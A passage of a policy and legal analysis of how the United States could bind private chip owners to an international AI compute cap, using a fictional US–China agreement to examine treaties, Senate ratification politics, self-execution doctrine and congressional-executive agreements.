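# Legal instruments for binding US private-sector compute under an international agreement

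## What a compute cap would require of the United States and its companies

A compute cap is a legal limit on compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It can limit the number of AI chips that someone may hold or operate, or the number of operations that someone may use in a single training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Several groups of researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI want such limits at the center of an international agreement led by the United States and China. Their reasons are mostly practical. Advanced chips are expensive and only a few firms can make them, so governments can count chips more easily than they can monitor software or ideas.

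Private companies own most of the American chips that such an agreement would restrict, and a promise from the US government to China does not by itself oblige them to switch anything off. The United States has to make the promise in a form that binds it, and then create a duty that US courts will enforce against the chips' owners. US law offers several ways to make a binding promise, and they differ in how far they also create that duty.

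### A fictional agreement and the real chip stock

In a fictional agreement, the United States and China each agree to hold no more than 10 million H100-equivalents in data centers on their own territory for five years, and to let inspectors in to check. (An H100-equivalent is a unit that counts AI chips by their performance relative to one H100, a processor Nvidia released in 2022.) In return, Washington relaxes its export controls on AI chips, a concession called chip relief from here on. Four US companies own 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a total of 12 million, all on US soil. The United States is therefore 2 million over its cap on the day the agreement takes effect, and the companies together have to give up one-sixth of what they own.

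These numbers are close to the real ones at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips, a figure from the research organization Epoch AI. The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share comes to a little over 14 million H100-equivalents. The companies have kept buying through 2026, so a real ceiling of 10 million would probably require larger cuts than the fictional one.

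The 14 million figure covers compute that US companies own anywhere in the world. A cap on chips "on their territory" needs a count by location, which would exclude American-owned chips in foreign data centers and include foreign-owned chips in American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, updated on November 12, 2026, that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are located, and negotiators would need something like it. Uncertainty in the estimates also matters. For Google's custom chips alone, Epoch AI gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference of 1.4 million, which is more than the smallest company in the example owns in total.

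The companies that use AI chips are also often not the ones that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes, and rent the rest from cloud providers. A cap on holding chips would legally bind the cloud providers, and developers like these would have less capacity to rent.

American legislators asked to approve the deal would know that equal ceilings would affect the two countries unequally. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips are attributed to China. Ceilings of 10 million each would force American companies to give up chips immediately but let China expand its stock to almost nine times its current size, and chip relief would help it do so. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a territorial ceiling would not count. The Institute for Progress,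 a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

### What published proposals would cap

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025)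 together outside a monitored facility.

The hardware limit supports the training limit because anyone who stays under the first would struggle to exceed the second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold.

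Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory reviewed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and tabulated the thresholds in the four that set them: the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The conversions into H100s below use the chip's peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

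| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Hardware banned above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
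| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest would ban training runs the size of some existing models, while the highest would ban only very large ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, both exceed their threshold. They deliberately set it low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because algorithms improve each year and get more out of the same compute.

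The fictional agreement caps a country's total stock of chips, which none of these thresholds does. Ten million H100s at 40% of peak could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about four minutes and 10²⁷ in under three days. Nobody has run one training job across that many chips, and the links between data centers would slow it down considerably, but the rough figures are enough to show that a country could respect the fictional ceiling and still train models far beyond anything MIRI would allow. A stock ceiling limits the total amount of AI work, including the everyday running of finished models. It is simpler to put into a legal text, and an inspector can check it by counting chips.

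A compute cap can also withstand more failures of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody is hiding them, that detection gets much worse below that size, and that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out. One undetected site of 100,000 would be 1% of the fictional ceiling, but it would be a complete failure of an agreement that allows 16 chips outside monitored facilities.

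Whatever the threshold, the proposals depend on access to buildings. Seven of the eight call for on-site inspectors, who in the United States would mostly enter private property. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, but they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "may bind earlier than technical limits," which seems likely for the American side of an agreement.

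### Where US–China talks stand

As of early December 2026 the two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of accidents. They have announced no limit on compute.

The current round began in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington days later. According to a White House fact sheet, they agreed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry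 gave similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In mid-November the notification mechanism was still not operational and officials were relying on direct contact, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with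 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The fictional example's central trade, chip relief for restraint, has real advocates. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* recounts that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested Washington consider looser export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. US policy, however, has been getting stricter. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. It also reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

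On December 3, the administration's AI task force met with the companies that have signed an AI safety accord with the White House, and they agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors, setting up internal controls and having board committees review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no limit on compute among the commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again later in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

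### Binding the country and binding the company

Even the modest incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

A compute cap has the same two parts, with far more money at stake: a commitment from the United States to China under international law, and an obligation on the four companies under US law. The obligation must specify how many chips each company may keep and what happens if it keeps more. Either part can exist without the other. Congress could cap American chips without an agreement with China, and a president could bind the United States to a cap that American companies have no legal duty to follow.

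The United States could make its commitment to China in any of three binding forms or one nonbinding form. Under US constitutional usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Congress authorizes a congressional-executive agreement beforehand, or approves it afterwards, by ordinary legislation. The president concludes a sole executive agreement on his own constitutional authority. A nonbinding commitment is a political promise between governments that creates no obligation under international law, though breaking it can still have serious consequences. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains that international lawyers use "treaty" for any binding agreement between states, so all three binding forms are treaties in that wider sense.

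Whether a binding agreement reaches companies directly depends on whether its provisions are self-executing, meaning that US courts can apply them without a further act of Congress. A provision that is not self-executing still binds the United States internationally, Mulligan writes, but it creates no rights or obligations that US courts will enforce. To create them, Congress must pass implementing legislation, a statute that turns the international obligation into duties for people and companies inside the country.

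### *Medellín v. Texas* and the wording of a cap

The leading modern case on self-execution is *Medellín v. Texas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for his part in the 1993 murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The police had never told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States had ratified. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, which ruled in *Avena* (2004) that 51 Mexican nationals, including Medellín, were entitled to a fresh review of their convictions and sentences.

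President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying that the United States would comply with the ruling by having state courts give effect to it. The Texas courts refused, because Medellín had raised his consular claim too late under state procedure. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3.

Everyone in the case accepted that the *Avena* judgment bound the United States under international law, but they disagreed about whether it was also law in Texas courts. Under the UN Charter, each member state "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches and "not a directive to domestic courts." He also noted that the Charter's remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the Security Council, a political body in which the United States has a veto. The majority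 then held that the president's memorandum could not make the judgment domestic law, because turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law is Congress's responsibility. Texas executed Medellín that August.

Suppose the fictional agreement reads "each party shall limit the AI chips in data centers on its territory to 10 million H100-equivalents." One argument that a court might apply this to the four companies without a statute is that the text uses the word "shall." Roberts noted that the Charter does not say the United States "shall" or "must" comply.

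That is probably not enough, and an older case helps explain why. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the Supreme Court considered a treaty with Spain under which certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed." Chief Justice John Marshall took this as a promise that Congress still had to carry out. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court reversed its reading of the same clause after consulting the Spanish text, which it read as confirming the grants directly. The English text said "shall" in both cases, but the outcome depended on whether the treaty itself confirmed the grants or only promised that someone would.

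In a treaty clause that begins "Each party shall limit", the United States promises to meet the limit, but no company is named. The companies have to give up 2 million H100-equivalents between them. A proportional cut would leave them with 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 million. An equal cut would take 500,000 from each, which is about a tenth of the largest fleet and more than 40% of the smallest. Nothing in the clause favors one division over another, so a court would have no legal basis for telling a company how many chips to give up. A cap also needs penalties and money for inspectors, and the usual view among US lawyers is that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public funds without legislation.

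The three dissenters in *Medellín* would have found more treaties self-executing. Justice Stephen Breyer argued that a treaty's text seldom settles whether it is self-executing, because countries differ in how they bring treaties into domestic law. He said courts should also ask whether a provision deals with individual rights and sets a standard judges can readily apply. A cap on the national total of chips would also fare poorly on this test.

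It is safer to assume that a compute ceiling in a treaty would need a statute to bind the companies. Negotiators could try to avoid this by naming the companies in the agreement, or by forbidding any person to operate more than a stated number of chips without a license. Such a provision would look much more like a rule a court could apply. But China would have little reason to write American licensing law into an international text, and the Senate can condition its consent on a declaration that the treaty's provisions are not self-executing. Without a statute, a president would need authority from outside the treaty to order the companies to comply.

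### When domestic law is missing

If Congress never passes the statute, the four companies can lawfully keep their 12 million H100-equivalents. The United States is then in breach of its promise to China and cannot use its own legal system as a defense.

The standard statement of this rule is Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (a different convention from the consular one in Medellín's case), under which a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. For example, the Supreme Court's ruling settled Medellín's case inside the United States, but in January 2009 the International Court found unanimously that the United States had violated international law by executing him despite its order of a stay the previous July.

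The principle is older than the convention, and the United States has benefited from it. During the Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States claimed compensation for the damage the ships did. Britain argued in part that its laws had not given it adequate means to stop the builders. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal rejected that defense and awarded the United States $15.5 million. A government would make much the same argument if it said it lacked the legal power to restrain its data center owners.

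Article 46 allows a narrow exception. A state can escape a treaty if its consent violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance about who may conclude treaties, and if the violation was "manifest," meaning objectively evident to any other state acting normally and in good faith. The exception does not cover Congress's failure to pass an implementing statute. It could matter if a president signed the chip agreement alone and a later administration claimed that the Constitution had required Congress or the Senate to approve it.

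That claim would be hard to win. As Mulligan notes, the United States makes most of its international commitments without the Senate procedure in the Constitution, so China could reasonably answer that nothing had looked wrong. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), where Nigeria contended that a boundary declaration signed by its head of state was invalid because the country's Supreme Military Council had not approved it. The court held that such a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has properly publicized it, and that governments have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional rules.

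China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, so it does not bind the country as a treaty. It still matters because much of it restates customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Mulligan reports that US courts and the executive branch generally accept it as custom on many matters, and one federal appeals court has called it an "authoritative guide." But Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told a Senate hearing in 2016 that in the Senate's opinion the convention departs from custom in important respects.

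The disagreement hardly matters for Article 27, since support for the rule goes back to the *Alabama* award. Article 46 is more open to dispute because the Senate has an obvious interest in reading it to mean that a president who bypasses the Senate has committed a manifest violation, while China would have an obvious interest in the opposite reading. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to avoid this dispute would ask for Congress or the Senate to approve the cap before either side gave anything up.

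## Treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate

A treaty made with the Senate's consent is the only kind of international agreement for which the Constitution sets out a procedure. A foreign government would therefore find the validity of an American promise hardest to question in this form. Senate consent is very difficult to obtain, however, and a compute cap would probably still need a statute.

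### From signature to ratification

The executive branch negotiates the treaty, usually without formally consulting the Senate, and an American official signs it. The signature does not yet bind the United States to the cap. The president then sends the text to the Senate and can suggest conditions for senators to attach.

The treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The committee can recommend approval or rejection, pass the treaty on without a recommendation, or do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty survives the end of a two-year Congress and stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back. A treaty that has reached the floor returns to the committee when a new Congress begins, and the committee has to report it again. If Trump and Xi signed the fictional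 agreement at the G20 summit this month, the senators who take office in January would almost certainly decide whether to approve it.

On the floor, senators can first amend the treaty's text, though they often agree unanimously to skip this stage. They then take up a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent and states any conditions. Amendments and conditions need only a simple majority, but the resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. Opponents can prolong the debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, but a treaty with enough support to pass will normally have those 60 votes.

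The president can decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate consents. If the president ratified it, the United States and China would exchange signed instruments of ratification, and the cap would take effect on the date set in the treaty.

### How conditions could hollow out the cap

If all 100 senators vote, 51 can attach a condition to a treaty, though the treaty then needs 67 votes for approval. Senators call these conditions RUDs, for reservations, understandings and declarations. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains how they differ. A reservation changes US obligations without changing the treaty's text. For example, when the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right for the United States to use them where they would reduce civilian casualties.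 An understanding is an interpretation of the text. A declaration states the Senate's view on a matter, often whether the treaty is self-executing.

If the Senate attached a reservation exempting chips that companies use to perform US government contracts, the four companies could bring the United States into full compliance by assigning their excess 2 million H100-equivalents to government work, without switching any off.

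An understanding could do the same damage while appearing less harmful. The fictional agreement limits the chips that each country may "hold" in data centers. Senators might state their understanding that a company holds a chip only while it is connected to power. Companies could then unplug 2 million chips, leave them in the building and reconnect them when the agreement expired, or earlier if inspections were rare.

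China would not have to accept the Senate's condition. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties treats a condition that changes a country's obligations as a reservation, whatever the Senate calls it, and prohibits reservations that defeat the purpose of the treaty. China could refuse to exchange instruments of ratification, or it could object and let the treaty take effect anyway. If it did the latter, the provisions that the reservation concerns would not apply between the two countries. That can be tolerable in a long treaty with many parties, but little of this agreement would remain without its one central provision.

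A Senate condition that China overlooked or chose to tolerate would also affect how American courts interpret the treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal courts have applied the Senate's understanding of "torture" under the Convention against Torture even where it may differ from the prevailing international interpretation. A Chinese inspector and an American judge could therefore disagree about whether an unplugged chip counts, and the company would only have to follow the judge's interpretation.

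The president can ratify a treaty with reservations, but if senators amend its text, he has to reopen negotiations. Opponents who lack the 34 votes to block the treaty might still find 51 for a popular-sounding amendment that China is certain to refuse.

When the Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in 1986, it required the president to hold back ratification until Congress had passed the implementing statute, which it did in 1988. Attaching the same condition to a chip treaty would prevent the United States from promising a cap that its companies had no duty to follow. But the House of Representatives could then stop the agreement by not voting on the statute.

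### Eleven Republican votes

Democrats will control 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 in the Senate that convenes in January 2027, CBS News (2026) reported after the last undecided race. The 56 include two senators who sit with the party but are not Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67, so a treaty supported by all 56 would still need 11 Republican votes.

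Absences lower the bar a little, because the two-thirds applies only to senators who vote. With 97 voting, a treaty needs 65.

The Democrats might not all vote the same way. The agreement would come from a Republican president and loosen export controls on China, which many Democrats want to keep tight. If ten Democrats voted no, the treaty would need 21 Republicans. The new Senate is also unusually hard to predict because nearly a fifth of its members were not there for recent debates on AI and China. CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in* describes the incoming class as the largest in almost five decades.

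There is some reason to think a Republican president could win approval for a compute treaty from a Democratic Senate. Ronald Reagan won approval of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93–5 in 1988, and George H. W. Bush won approval of the first START treaty by 93–6 in 1992, both from Senates with Democratic majorities. Senators find it harder to accuse a president of their own party of weakness toward an adversary. But senators of both parties were more willing to vote together then, and those treaties did not require private companies to give anything up.

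### The Test Ban and New START votes

Two later votes, both under Democratic presidents, went much less smoothly. They were on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear test explosions, and New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

| | Test Ban Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 24, 1996 | April 8, 2010 |
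| Sent to the Senate | September 1997 | May 2010 |
| Final vote | October 13, 1999 | December 22, 2010 |
| Result | 48 for, 51 against, 1 "present" | 71 for, 26 against |
| Votes needed | 66 | 65 |
| Republicans in favor | 4 | 13 |

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to move the Test Ban Treaty forward for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal with other treaties first. Democrats threatened to hold up Senate business unless they got a vote. Majority Leader Trent Lott, a Republican, offered a vote within about two weeks, and they accepted even though they were far short of the Republican support they needed. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had been quietly lining up opponents for months.

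President Bill Clinton had already promised safeguards, including funding to maintain the warheads without testing and a commitment to be ready to withdraw if officials could no longer vouch for a critical weapon. Critics still doubted that the United States could detect very small foreign tests or keep its own arsenal reliable. Once defeat looked certain, the two sides bargained mainly over how to avoid the vote. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, and Clinton asked for one too. Lott wanted an assurance that the treaty would not come up again before the next president took office. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few Republicans refused.

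The rushed schedule clearly hurt the treaty's chances. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported most arms control treaties, complained about it and voted no. But the treaty fell 18 votes short, and more time might not have won over that many senators.

President Barack Obama and his allies prepared New START more carefully. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 14–4, with three Republicans in favor, including Lugar. The military leadership supported it, and so did five former Republican secretaries of state, who published a joint article in December. The earlier START treaty had expired a year before, so American inspectors no longer had access to Russian bases. This gave senators who worried about Russian cheating a reason to vote yes.

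Obama also made concessions to win votes. After Kyl pressed for more spending on nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, Obama planned to spend about $85 billion on them over ten years. Kyl still voted no, but both Republican senators from Tennessee, where a nuclear weapons plant stood to benefit, voted yes. Obama also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defense plans. John McCain wanted to go further by deleting a passage about missile defense from the treaty's preamble, which would have sent the text back to Moscow. The Senate rejected his amendment 37–59.

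Timing also mattered, because the Democratic caucus was about to shrink from 58 to 53 after losses in the midterm elections. The treaty needed at most nine Republican votes in December but would have needed 14 in January.

If every Democrat in the new Senate supported a compute cap, it would get 69 votes with thirteen Republicans, the number who backed New START, but only 60 with four, the number who backed the Test Ban. How many Republicans would support it probably depends on what the president can offer them. Obama's $85 billion required nothing from Russia, so he could make a deal with senators without renegotiating with Moscow. For a compute cap, Republican skeptics would most likely ask for less chip relief, but chip relief is what China gets in return for its own limits. The president would need to offer something else, such as money for American chip factories or for the Pentagon's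 own computing.

A vote like the one on New START would also accomplish less for a compute cap, because the president could not give four cloud companies the orders he can give the military. The US government owned the missiles that New START limited, so once the treaty was in force the president could order the military to remove them.

### How few treaties the Senate approves

Presidents now mostly avoid this procedure. Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which do not go through it. From 2021 through 2023, the Senate held recorded final votes on only three treaties: NATO membership for Finland and Sweden, the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, and a tax treaty with Chile. The Chilean treaty passed 95–2 in June 2023, more than 13 years after the two governments signed it. With so little opposition, most of that delay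 was not caused by difficulty in reaching a two-thirds majority.

The two-thirds rule can also block treaties that most senators support. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61–38 for the UN disability rights convention, five votes short, although its supporters argued that it would require no change in American law. A compute cap would require substantial changes, and the affected companies would have a strong reason to seek the 34 votes that would block it.

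### What a treaty adds to Congress's power

A self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute. It overrides state law and any earlier federal statute that conflicts with it, and Congress can override it with a later statute. A ceiling on the national stock of chips is probably not self-executing, so this rank would be of little use. The treaty might still give Congress more power to pass the implementing statute.

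Congress can normally legislate only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states and the people. In the 1910s Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal district courts held that it intruded on the states' control over wildlife. The United States then made a treaty to protect the same birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to implement it. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled against the state, 7–2. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if it could not have passed them without the treaty.

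This could be an advantage of choosing a treaty. Mulligan notes that some scholars think the *Holland* rule does not cover executive agreements, so a statute implementing one might have to rest on Congress's ordinary powers.

Congress's power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce is very likely enough to support a compute cap, because the Supreme Court has read that power broadly. The closest precedent is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which also concerned a quota. Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of about 11 acres of wheat and planted 23. He argued that the extra wheat was for use on his own farm. The Court upheld his penalty for exceeding the allotment, because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national price. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied similar reasoning to marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use.

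A cloud company is an easier case than either of these. It buys chips made mostly in Taiwan and sells computing to customers across the country. The main modern limits on the commerce power also come from cases about different kinds of laws. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on having guns near schools because gun possession there was not an economic activity. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices said Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance. A compute cap restricts a business companies are already in and does not force anyone to buy anything.

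Congress would therefore be unwise to rely on *Holland* alone, especially because some judges want to abandon it. Mulligan reports that a federal appeals court remarked in 2022 that the decision "might rest on shaky ground." A safer statute would include findings about how large data centers affect interstate and foreign commerce, and keep the treaty as a second justification.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) matters more for how Congress words the statute. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on a friend's car, mailbox and door handle after learning that her husband had fathered the friend's child. The friend suffered a minor thumb burn. The statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention was worded broadly enough to cover what Bond had done, and federal prosecutors charged her under it. Bond argued that only the states could prosecute such a local crime and asked the Court to limit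 or overturn *Holland*.

All nine justices agreed that her conviction could not stand, but the majority did not reconsider *Holland*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts should not assume Congress meant a law to cover ordinary local crime unless Congress had said so clearly. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought the statute plainly covered Bond, and they would have rejected Holmes's view of Congress's power.

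A site with 100,000 AI chips is clearly not a local matter, but a court might treat a much smaller violation as one. Under the strict limit in MIRI's draft, someone with 17 H100-equivalents in a garage would be in violation. If Congress simply banned "computing activity inconsistent with the agreement," a judge might follow *Bond* and rule that the ban didn't cover the garage owner. The judge would have much less room to do so if the statute specified the number of chips and explicitly applied the limit to private individuals.

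### The Senate's claim over arms control

Senators have long claimed that agreements like this one must go to the Senate as treaties. When the Senate approved the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. But a 1961 statute generally allows such limits through either a treaty or further legislation, as Mulligan notes.

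It is unclear whether a compute cap falls under either rule. A chip that runs office software for paying customers is not ordinarily considered an armament. But the United States restricts chip exports to China partly because the chips have military uses, and a cap on all compute in US territory would also cover Pentagon data centers unless the agreement exempted them. An administration that called the cap an ordinary commercial agreement would have trouble explaining why the agreement required inspectors. Members of the Foreign Relations Committee would object, and the president might need their votes for the implementing statute.

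The better argument for a treaty is political, because approval by 67 senators would require support from both parties. Those senators could then provide more than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on the statute. China would also have some evidence that the cap could survive a change of party in the White House, although a later president might still be able to withdraw without asking the Senate.

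### What happens while the Senate deliberates

Delay is a more serious problem for a compute cap than for most treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12. Even with a determined president's support, New START took eight and a half months from signature to Senate approval, long enough for a company to build two data centers in succession at the four-month pace.

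The companies would also have a reason to buy chips quickly, since an owner with more chips might expect a larger quota. If the four together added 250,000 H100-equivalents a month while the Senate deliberated, the American excess would grow from 2 million to more than 4 million. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before ratification, but that duty falls on the government, and the companies would still be free to buy chips.

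Negotiators and Congress could weaken this incentive by basing each company's quota on how many chips it owned on the day the treaty was signed. In the example, the quotas would stay at 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 million however many chips the companies bought afterwards. A company that kept buying would be paying for hardware it expected to give up, unless it was betting that the Senate would reject the treaty.

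## Agreements approved by a majority of both houses of Congress

A president who lacks the support of 67 senators for a treaty capping compute can instead seek a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation. This requires fewer Senate votes than a treaty but also a majority in the House. The same statute can impose the cap on US companies.

### Authorization in advance and approval afterwards

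Congress can authorize a type of agreement before the president negotiates it, or it can vote on the finished text. As early as 1792, Congress authorized the postmaster general in advance to arrange exchanges of mail with foreign postmasters, and the many postal agreements that followed never went to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001).

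Modern authorizations often set numerical limits. Under a 2015 trade law, the president could agree with another country to cut existing tariffs by up to 50%, within certain limits, without returning to Congress. Trump used this power for agreements with Japan in 2019 and the European Union in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). A similar law for chips might let the president accept a national ceiling of at least 10 million H100-equivalents for up to five years if China accepted the same ceiling and inspections. The agreement could then take effect on signature, without a waiting period in which companies could buy more chips. But the statute would be public, so China's negotiators would know the lowest ceiling the president could accept.

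A vaguer authorization would be risky, because the Supreme Court has become reluctant to read general language as granting powers of great economic importance. If Congress merely told the president to seek agreements that reduce the dangers of AI, the companies would argue that it had never approved a cap.

For trade agreements, Congress has often combined the two methods. It authorizes negotiations for a limited period but requires both houses to pass a bill before the agreement can take effect (Congressional Research Service, 2002). This seems the better model for a compute cap, since members of Congress could set negotiating goals early and still see the text before voting.

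Congress can also approve an agreement implicitly by funding it. NAFTA, the free trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that took effect in 1994, came with separate agreements on labor and the environment. Congress funded the US share of the commissions those agreements created but never expressly approved the agreements. China should not accept that kind of approval for a cap, because funding inspectors would not require companies to give up their chips.

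### One statute for the promise and the cap

In the fictional example, the statute's first section would approve the agreement and authorize the president to notify China that the United States accepts it. Later sections would set the four companies' quotas, for instance by cutting each one's stock by a sixth. Because the president would sign all the sections together, the United States would not be promising China a cap that its own companies could ignore.

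Congress already approves trade agreements by a majority vote of both houses and changes the relevant domestic law in the same act. The House therefore votes before the United States makes any commitment, whereas with a treaty it can refuse to pass the implementing statute after the Senate has consented.

Members of Congress could also bargain over the quotas without reopening the talks with China. If the senators from the smallest company's home state insisted that it keep all 1.2 million of its chips, the other three companies would have to share 8.8 million, and their average cut would rise from about 16.7% to 18.5%. China would have no reason to object, because the national total would still be 10 million. An amendment exempting chips used in medical research could give China a reason to object, because it could push the national total above the ceiling.

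### The 60-vote threshold and how trade bills avoided it

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but opponents can usually keep debate going until 60 senators vote to end it. This threshold is three-fifths of all sitting senators, so it does not fall when senators are absent, unlike the threshold for treaties, which is two-thirds of those present.

Democrats will control 56 Senate seats from January, and a bill would still need much less Republican support than a treaty. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that the vice president supports the agreement.

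| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree | Republicans needed if ten Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
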